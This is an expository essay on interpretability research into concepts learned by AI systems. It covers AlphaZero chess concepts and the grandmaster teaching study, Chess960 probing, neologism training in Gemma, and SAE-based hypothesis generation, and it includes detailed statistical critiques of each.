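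The researchers compared their probes with probes trained on the raw input, on a network with random weights, and on random labels. For many concepts, the probes on the input and the random network scored low. Scores for the probes on AlphaZero rose sharply after about 32,000 training steps and increased with depth over roughly the first ten layers. AlphaZero had therefore made these concepts easier to read than they were in the input, which many of the language-model probes could not show.

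McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. They suggest that Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little. "Stockfish's evaluation" is therefore only an approximate label for what the probe reads.

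McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes like these show correlation, not causation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a way to test whether Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, uses a concept. The test makes the concept's direction stronger or weaker inside the network and measures how many puzzles the network solves. It uses half of the puzzles to choose the strength and the other half to calculate the score, and it puts 50 random directions through the same procedure. The concept's direction has to do better than the random ones before its effect can count as evidence for the concept.

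In AlphaZero's later layers, most scores for human concepts levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's internal states down into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. An unexplained pattern could be an unfamiliar concept, but it could also be noise or a familiar concept mixed with something else.

### Chosen and rejected lines

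Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans. For a given position, they took the line of play that the search chose and a line that it rated as clearly worse. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's internal state at one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ its state after *t* moves of the rejected line. The concept is a vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t* up to *T*

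where *T* is the length of the line. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁ pushes most of *v*'s entries to zero, as the similar term does in an SAE. If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

An all-zero *v* satisfies every constraint as stated but is useless, so the problem needs a margin, for example that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ exceed *v*·*z*⁻ₜ by at least 1. Suppose a state consists of three numbers, and after each of three moves the chosen line's state minus the rejected line's is (2, 1, −1), (1, −2, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The solution is then *v* = (1, 0, 0), because only the first number is higher along the chosen line every time.

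To narrow down the possible vectors, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. But layer 19, one of the two layers they used, has 16,384 numbers, and a few lines of play supply far fewer constraints. Some vector will nearly always fit, even when the lines differ for no common reason, so finding one is no evidence of a concept. The team expected many of its vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply to only one position.

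The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Elo is the usual chess rating, and a 75-point gap means the stronger player should score about 61% against the weaker. Concepts that explain these disagreements are likely ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each vector, the team then searched for other positions in which the vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one at every move. These positions are examples of the concept and can serve as puzzles whose solution is AlphaZero's move. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn on that side. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board.

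### Teaching a weaker network

The first filter tests whether a concept's examples can teach anything. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, and the teacher is the fully trained one. The team measured their overlap, the share of positions in which both networks give the highest probability to the same move, and chose the latest version whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. They divided the examples at random into a training set and a test set, and trained the student to minimise

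Σ KL(teacher's move probabilities, student's move probabilities)

over the training set. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the student then agrees with the teacher more often on the test set, it has learned something that carries over to new positions.

The student might improve by training on any positions from a much stronger player's games, so the team trained another copy of it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This copy improved significantly less on the concept's test positions than the student trained on the concept's examples. After 50 passes through a small set of a concept's examples, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. When the student was chosen by the overlap rule, this filter removed 97.6% of the candidate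 concepts.

The comparison with random positions is a good control, but it doesn't isolate the concept. Even on random positions, students taught with a concept's examples did better than students taught with random positions, so the examples seem to be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from harder positions. Teaching a third student with examples of a different discovered concept would keep the difficulty about the same. If that student did just as well on the first concept's test positions, the improvement would have little to do with the vector *v*.

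Teachability also doesn't show that a concept is new. Every club player knows the knight fork, but it would pass this test if the student hadn't learned it yet.

### A score for novelty

To find where new concepts might be, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from games between grandmasters through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they counted the independent directions that the network's internal states covered.

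| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions than the grandmasters' games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, but not in the input, so the team looked for concepts in those two layers. With only one count for each kind of game, we can't tell how much two samples of grandmasters' games would differ. AlphaZero's games may also miss some directions that the grandmasters' games cover, despite the higher count.

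The second filter gives each concept a novelty score. Let *h*₁ to *h*ₖ be the *k* main directions among the states from human games, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ those from AlphaZero's games. The score is

min_β ‖*v* − Σ β_i *h*_i‖² − min_γ ‖*v* − Σ γ_i *a*_i‖²

Each term measures how much of *v* is left over after rebuilding it as closely as possible from one set of directions. (The journal article takes these directions from the matrix *U* of a singular value decomposition, but those have one entry per position. The directions that can add up to *v* are in the matrix *V*.) A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

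The score compares two reconstructions, so a concept can pass even if it can be reconstructed fairly well from human games. Suppose *v* has length 1, the human directions capture 62% of its squared length and AlphaZero's capture 70%. The score is 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08, which counts as novel at that value of *k*. Concepts found in AlphaZero's own games may also have an advantage when the directions come from such games. Finding familiar concepts, such as king safety, in the same way and counting how many pass would test the filter. If about 73% passed, the same share as for the discovered concepts, the filter would not be measuring novelty.

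A more basic problem is that the score compares the positions people reach with those AlphaZero reaches, because both sets of games go through AlphaZero's network. It doesn't measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand a queen sacrifice but never play it, because opponents see it coming and avoid it. The idea would then be in the grandmaster's analysis but not in the recorded games. People may also know a plan but reject it as too risky, in which case the difference is one of judgement. Conversely, a human idea that doesn't help AlphaZero play might leave no trace in its network.

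Schut and colleagues chose the score to avoid arguments about novelty that they considered partly subjective. They point out that any description of a complex chess idea will resemble something already known. The score avoids this difficulty because it measures only whether AlphaZero's games contain more of something than a sample of human games does.

### Four grandmasters

The team then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders, could learn the concepts. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. In the first phase, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team didn't tell them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and gave them no written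 explanations.

According to the 2023 preprint, the grandmasters worked at home and had two hours for each test and one hour for studying. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
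| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The counts come from the journal article. The preprint gives the last grandmaster's second score as 44%, which is 7 of 16.

All four grandmasters improved, and their pooled score rose by 22 percentage points. If every puzzle were an independent trial, the 95% interval for that rise would be about 4 to 40 points. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the answers come from four people and 13 concepts and so aren't independent. The first grandmaster also accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise of 16 points with an interval of about −5 to 38.

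Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they call statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right if the other numbers are. The gains are whole numbers that add up to 11, and they vary least if five concepts gained two puzzles, three gained one, three stayed level and two lost one. Even then the standard deviation is 1.14, and the standard error is

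1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

The average gain would still be significant at the 5% level with a standard error of 0.32, but not with one above about 0.39. A cruder test counts only whether scores rose or fell. Of the ten concepts whose scores changed, eight went up, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

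### Why else might scores rise?

The grandmaster study had no comparison group, although the test on networks did. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, or to puzzles for other concepts, before taking the same final test. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts they studied.

Schut and colleagues discuss an alternative explanation, that the grandmasters may have started looking for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The team thinks this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. But if the natural move was usually wrong in the first set of puzzles, even a world champion could learn from a dozen solutions to distrust it in the next set. Learning this surface pattern could raise scores on all 13 concepts without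 the grandmasters learning any of them.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with the kind of comparison needed for AlphaZero's concepts. Learners practised forks and pins with recommended moves and received no explanation, a placebo explanation or a useful one, then solved test puzzles. The equivalent of the placebo for AlphaZero would be real AlphaZero solutions unrelated to the concepts in the final test.

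A simpler version needs no additional grandmasters. Each grandmaster's final test could include puzzles for a concept they had not studied. If they improved as much on that concept as on the ones they had studied, the improvement would be general. Shuffling the labels on a model's features is a similar check.

The puzzles also differed between the two tests. The team assigned them at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily be harder than the other. Researchers usually have half the participants take the sets in the opposite order. That wasn't possible here because the team gave each grandmaster different concepts so that they could try out as many as possible.

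Another difficulty is that the grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, and AlphaZero's choice of move can depend on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' move preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good.

| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
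|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Moving the pawn would match the preference of two of the networks but not the other two. These are preferences before any search, whereas the puzzle solutions came from the search, and in some puzzles only one plan keeps an advantage. But a grandmaster's score could still rise because they had learned AlphaZero's preferences, without their chess improving. Another strong program could distinguish learned preferences from better chess by measuring how much worse each move the grandmasters chose was than the best one. Marking the reasoning also involves judgement, so the marker should not know which test an answer came from.

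A larger study with world champions is hardly practical. If a comparison group scored 40% on the final test and the group that studied the right concepts scored 47%, the study would need about 780 puzzles per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per puzzle, that is 130 hours of work for each group. Weaker players are easier to recruit, and the puzzles are public, although AlphaZero's code and the grandmasters' individual answers are not. But champions may already know a concept that is new to weaker players.

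Schut and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. Other researchers have been less careful. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) credits the study with identifying "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans". In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues refer to "superhuman chess concepts", but also warn that superhuman knowledge is hard to validate directly. They suggest teaching such concepts through conversation, using new words for them.

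### The bishop and the pawn

One of the 13 concepts shows how hard it is to decide whether a concept is new. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Black then castles, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. Schut and colleagues report that White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

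In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one possible continuation, White sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of its own king, to gain space. The grandmaster also missed this idea and later called the b4 advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness is not a new idea and that elements of the concept are known from other contexts. They think the novelty lies in combining these elements in these positions. They also concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a great many good moves.

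Testing what the vector responds to could give a stricter description. In the bishop puzzle, one could put Black's pawn back on h7, where the queen sacrifice fails, and see whether *v* still favours the line with the sacrifice. If it does, *v* may respond to queen sacrifices in general. If *v* favours the line only when the pawn is on h6, a description involving the weakened king becomes more plausible. One could then give strong players that description and ask them to pick the concept's examples out of a mixed set of puzzles.

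To find out whether the concept is a combination of known ones, researchers could replace the directions from human games in the novelty score with vectors for concepts that people have already named, such as space, king safety and queen sacrifices, and see how much of *v* is left over. This would come closer to measuring what people know. Schut and colleagues took a step in this direction by graphing how the concept relates to known ones. The graph shows positive links to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces, which fits the two puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of the concept these links leave unexplained.

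A small remainder would mean that AlphaZero had combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. That could still be worth learning, since much of a strong player's skill is knowing when a familiar idea applies. A large remainder would be less conclusive, because the list of named concepts could be incomplete or the vector could contain noise. Researchers could also search a database of human games for earlier examples of the same manoeuvre followed by the same kind of sacrifice.

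The grandmasters described some of the ideas as "something new", and they are better placed than almost anyone to notice novelty. This suggests that the concepts are new but doesn't settle the question, because the grandmasters were judging particular moves and plans, and nobody had told them which puzzles illustrated the same concept. New moves in individual positions are common in chess, whereas the larger claim is that the same unfamiliar idea is behind a whole set of moves.

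### Randomised starting positions

The examples of a chess concept may also share a simpler feature, such as a pawn arrangement typical of a particular opening. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested human concepts for this problem using Chess960, a form of chess that randomises the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. The rules are nearly the same as in standard chess, but memorised openings are useless.

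They studied a language-model-style network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search, but plays Chess960 much worse. Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost (a secure advanced square for a knight). The team trained three kinds of probe on standard positions, one adapted from Schut and colleagues' method, and tested them on both forms of chess. These are the accuracies of the adapted method.

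| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues report accuracy drops of 10% to 20% across all methods, but their results show smaller drops. Over the six concepts and three probes, the 18 drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four reach 10 points, and only ten reach 10% of the original accuracy.

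They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The drop shows that something the probes used in standard positions was less reliable in Chess960, but that could be a fault of the probes. A probe for knight outposts may have learned which pawn structures usually come with an outpost, even if the network also represents the outpost itself. Training new probes on Chess960 positions could have separated these explanations. The team did this, and the new probes were more accurate on Chess960 than the old ones for nine of the 18 combinations of concept and probe, and less accurate for the other nine. The result is inconclusive because the new probes had only 40 positions per concept to learn from.

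The accuracy on standard chess is also hard to interpret, because the study reports no score for probes on the raw board or on a network with random weights. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift from human towards "alien" representations, but the early layers are closest to the input and may simply pass on the board, where an open file or an advanced pawn is already visible. McGrath and colleagues had the baselines to rule this out, and they found that many concepts in AlphaZero became easier to read over the first ten layers.

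The decline in later layers may also have a simpler explanation. Two of the three probes read only the token used to evaluate the chosen move. By layer 15, that token may contain mostly the evaluation, while information about outposts remains in other tokens. The third probe read every token and its accuracy also declined, but it was the least accurate of the three throughout, so its decline is weak evidence that the information was gone.

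Nobody seems to have tried the same test on the concepts the grandmasters studied. A researcher could take AlphaZero's vector for the bishop manoeuvre and search Chess960 positions for new examples. If strong players recognised the same idea in them, the concept could not depend on one family of openings. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a version of AlphaZero trained only on standard chess might evaluate the unfamiliar positions badly, and the lines it chose would then be poor examples of any concept.

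## Concepts in text that have no name yet

A grandmaster can study an unfamiliar chess idea by playing through AlphaZero's lines, without having a word for it. Researchers who find an unfamiliar concept in a language model usually have to describe it in existing words. To get around this, they have either invented a word and trained the model to respond to it, or treated an ordinary description as a hypothesis and tested whether it predicts anything in new texts.

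### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect even the concepts that the two seem to share to differ on close inspection. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI described in 2017, whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. The name "sentiment neuron" makes it look as if the neuron represents a human concept. They would call it sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out how it differs from sentiment.

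McDermott's suggestion of calling a program's main loop "G0034" had the same purpose. But people can also use a new word in ordinary sentences. For example, if good_M means "good by the model's standards", and those standards match ours except that they favor long answers, a user can ask for a good_M answer that is short.

One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in existing words can express any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that long descriptions are clumsy to use and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe one every time we mentioned it. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it leaves open that existing words might be able to describe the concept, so it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title.

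### Training a word into a model

To teach a model a new word, the researchers add a token to its vocabulary and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each prompt *x* comes with a chosen response *y*_c that shows the concept and a rejected response *y*_r that doesn't. Training then looks for the new word's embedding *E*_w that minimises the average of

*L*(*x*, *y*_c, *y*_r)

where the loss *L* falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

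In one demonstration, the word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model nearly always picked 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. Gemma's guesses varied much more when the prompt included the new word.

Variety is a human concept, so that experiment only taught the model something people already understood. To learn a concept from the model instead, the team had Gemma answer the same instructions several times and score its own answers, then trained good_M on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When the team asked for "extremely good_M" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" ones. The difference is in the right direction, but the team gives no scores for the ordinary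 word "good", so we can't tell whether good_M means anything that "good" doesn't.

### Testing a model's own definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts in a later Gemma model and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each word closed:

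(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2 sentences would close 98% of the gap.

The team then asked Gemma for synonyms of each new word, and then gave it a twelve-item questionnaire about the word's meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the questionnaire answers into a definition. To check the results, the team replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or definition and measured the gap again, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

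| Training examples | New word | Definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Plug-in evaluation is a good test because a definition can't pass just by sounding plausible, but the test measures only one aspect of the answers. The definition for wrong answers is an instruction to give random words, strings of characters and misspellings, and it closed 127% of the gap. Gibberish and confident falsehoods both count as wrong, so the score can't show whether the definition describes the kind of wrong answer the model learned. Comparing the answers' length, spelling and fluency as well would make the test stricter.

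Gemini may also have inferred some concepts from the style of Gemma's replies. The team suspects this for "like", a word Gemma may have used often in its questionnaire answers. The same could happen with brevity, since a one-sentence reply shows it without describing it. Rewriting all the replies in a uniform style before Gemini reads them would remove this clue.

Gemma generated an unexpected synonym for the single-sentence word: "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini's median from 37 to 4. The team calls this a machine-only synonym, a word that to people seems unrelated but has the same effect on models. Another proposed synonym, "record", had no effect, so an odd word in the prompt doesn't always shorten the answer. But the team reports no test with people, some of whom might also keep "a lack answer" short.

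### One word for a mixture

All seven of those concepts already had names. The team came closer to an unnamed concept with a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. I will use "likely" only in this sense.

The team trained it together with words for "short" and "numerical" (containing more digits). The table shows the share of answers that met each standard.

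| New words in the prompt | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |

The word for "likely" produced likely answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the team put five examples in the prompt instead. The word for "short" produced likely answers at least as often, at 72%. The two words had similar effects on all three measures, so the word for "likely" may mostly mean "short".

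The team argues that it means more than that, because few answers were short when the prompt asked for answers that were both numerical and likely. Adding "likely" to "numerical" raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short. But it also lowered the share of numerical answers from 97% to 77%, so the extra meaning could be a preference for fewer digits.

A new word avoids the misleading associations of an old one, but it can also make a mixture look like a single concept. Training will produce an embedding for any set of chosen and rejected answers, whether or not the chosen ones have anything in common. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that new words don't settle whether an explanation reflects the model's concepts. As a control, researchers could train a word on answers they had sorted at random into chosen and rejected. If Gemma defined that word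 just as fluently, a fluent definition would be little evidence that a word names a real concept.

### Discovering concepts and using them

The second approach keeps ordinary words and uses them to predict something measurable. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this approach well, partly in response to two large evaluations in which SAEs had done badly. In the first, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's internal state. In the second, across 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them.

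Peng and colleagues point out that all these tasks begin with an already specified concept. A researcher who knows the concept can train a probe for it or ask a language model to look for it. SAE features are also at a disadvantage because an SAE's copy of the internal state contains less information than the original. But they expect SAEs to help find concepts that nobody has thought of, which neither a probe nor a request can list. In one of their examples, researchers studying how a model adds 36 and 59 found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 and 50.

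Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery, since the final test doesn't use them. This is the strongest part of the argument, though it means the feature is a source of ideas and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The 2026 version also notes increasingly positive results for SAEs on known concepts, so the distinction between discovery and work on known concepts is about where SAEs have the greater advantage.

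### From headlines to hypotheses

Peng and colleagues cite HypotheSAEs as one of the existing successes. Movva, Peng and colleagues introduced this method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). It trains an SAE on text embeddings, in which a language model summarises each text as 1,536 numbers. A regression that sets most weights to zero then picks the 20 features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks. GPT-4o describes each feature after comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly. The smaller GPT-4o-mini then reads held-out texts and marks which fit each description.

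The team counted a hypothesis as significant if its marks helped predict the outcome in a regression that included all 20 hypotheses. They set the threshold at *p* < 0.0025 to allow for the number of tests. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts and names the groups, HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from examples, and NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons.

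| Held-out texts | Outcome | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 pairs of Upworthy headlines | Which got more clicks | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 Yelp restaurant reviews | Star rating | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 12,000 speeches in Congress, 2005–07 | Speaker's party | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and no other method produced more than 24. NLParam and HypoGeniC learned from only a sample of the reviews and speeches, to limit costs. However, they learned from all the training headlines, and their results were furthest behind on that dataset.

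The effects are often small. Mentioning surprise or shock predicts more clicks, and asking the reader a question predicts fewer, but no single headline hypothesis has an AUROC above 0.58. All 20 together reach 0.69. Upworthy showed its readers competing headlines at random, so the wording caused the difference in clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell which part of the wording was responsible.

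### Predictive, but new to whom?

Movva and colleagues judged the novelty of their own hypotheses by comparing them with earlier studies of the same data. For the speeches, they used 300 phrases that an earlier study had found typical of one party or the other. The phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. The team generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding the hypotheses raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 stayed significant when the regression included the phrases. For headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses stayed significant when the regression included five hypotheses from an earlier study, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70.

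These results show only that the hypotheses add information to two particular studies, not that they are new to people. In the main experiment, one significant hypothesis about speeches was that Democrats were more likely to criticise Republican leaders and the Bush administration's handling of the Iraq war. Another was that Republicans more often said "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural phrase that the party running the chamber has more reason to use. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that researchers can account for known influences when selecting features, which could filter out some findings of this kind.

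A hypothesis can also stay significant when it only rewords an old one. The headline results include "being surprised, shocked, or unprepared" and "a surprising or unexpected action or outcome" as separate findings, and the restaurant results include several versions of rude staff. GPT-4o-mini makes errors when it labels which texts match a description, so a second wording can add information about the same concept. The team could measure this by rewording the five earlier headline hypotheses and counting how many of the new versions qualify as discoveries.

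Some of the findings about headlines make earlier ones more precise. Earlier researchers had found that emotionally intense words attract clicks, and HypotheSAEs narrowed this to surprise and shock. Peng and colleagues report that raters found the method's hypotheses more helpful than those of other methods, but a hypothesis can be helpful without being new. Specialists in marketing or politics who didn't know where each hypothesis came from could judge novelty better, especially if they also searched the literature.

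*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends formally testing large numbers of generated hypotheses. This protects against chance findings, but a well-known fact would easily pass such a test.

### When the description replaces the feature

Movva and colleagues prove that a faithful description of a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

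|*S*(description) − *S*(feature)| ≤ δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts that don't fit the description, share that don't activate the feature)

The guarantee is weak at the accuracy the team achieved. For the restaurant reviews, they generated ten descriptions of each feature, and the best ones had a median F1 of 0.79. At least one of precision and recall must then be 0.79 or lower, so δ is at least 0.21. None of the significant headline hypotheses has an *S* above 0.26, so with descriptions of similar quality the inequality would guarantee almost nothing, and the evidence has to come from the held-out test.

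However, that test evaluates the description, not the feature. GPT-4o gave two fluent descriptions of one restaurant feature. The first, billing disputes or refunds, accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings, and the second, the management's attempts to respond to a complaint, accounted for 0.3%. Here the description that fit the feature better also predicted ratings better, as it did for 17 of 20 features. But a description could misrepresent its feature and still pass the test if it named something else that predicts ratings. That wouldn't matter to a restaurant owner, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what the feature tracks.

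The researcher's choice of examples also affects how broad the description is. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, using only the strongest examples could produce a label such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general. The team chose a wider range of examples to make the descriptions about as broad as Wikipedia's own categories. This is reasonable for recovering those categories, but it could hide a concept that cuts across them.

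A feature may capture something interesting that its description leaves out. On the restaurant reviews, the share of variation explained fell by 0.06 when the team replaced the 20 features with their descriptions. The team suggested that the descriptions could be imperfect, that GPT-4o-mini could have applied them badly, or that yes-or-no marks could have lost information about degree. An unnamed concept would show up as a loss from imperfect descriptions, so it would help to separate that loss from the other two.

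### Can other people apply the description?

HypotheSAEs relies on one language model to apply its descriptions. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, require two independent readers to apply a description to new texts in the same way. They measure this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

where *p*_o is how often the readers agree and *p*_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 headlines as being about protest, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 headlines, which sounds good, but they would agree on about 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.44. Wang and colleagues require at least 0.70.

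The features come from a language model comparing similar texts with different outcomes, not from inside a network. The model proposes features that might explain the difference, and two other models separately apply each definition. Across ten tasks, this method had almost the same average accuracy as an earlier one in which a single model both proposes and applies the concepts (0.708 and 0.707), but people agreed much more about the new method's features. On sarcasm, κ between human readers was 0.69, compared with 0.27 for the earlier method. On science and technology news, it was 0.68 compared with 0.45.

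Some of this clarity comes from choosing surface patterns, since many of the definitions are rules that software can apply, such as whether a text contains a final game score. For five science and technology features that required reading comprehension, κ was 0.75 between the two language models but 0.39 between people. Five features are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that agreement between models can't replace agreement between people.

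Wang and colleagues also require that a feature not restate the outcome. In the earlier method, "mention of athlete or sports team" identified sports news with 97% accuracy, but this feature explains almost nothing about how sports news differs from other news. Some of the restaurant hypotheses have the same weakness, since describing poor service is close to giving a low rating.

Requiring features to be clearly defined can reduce accuracy when the relevant signal is hard to put into words. In a test on fake reviews, the clearly defined features reached an accuracy of 0.60, while a probe on text embeddings reached 0.87. Unnamed concepts could account for some of that gap, but a classifier that used just 22 words reached 0.74, so much of the gap may come from word choice.

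### Predicting new cases

A description is only one way to pass on a concept, and a person may learn it from examples without being able to define it. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on learning from models through conversation, therefore suggest testing whether people can predict the concept in new cases. The person sees a new input *x*, and perhaps the model's output *y*, and guesses the concept's value. The researcher compares the guess with the true value,

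*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

which comes from the model. The function *f* could be whether a particular neuron is active or whether the model would rate an answer as good, so the concept doesn't need a name. If researchers can't compute *f* for new cases, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a relevant task, such as winning chess games.

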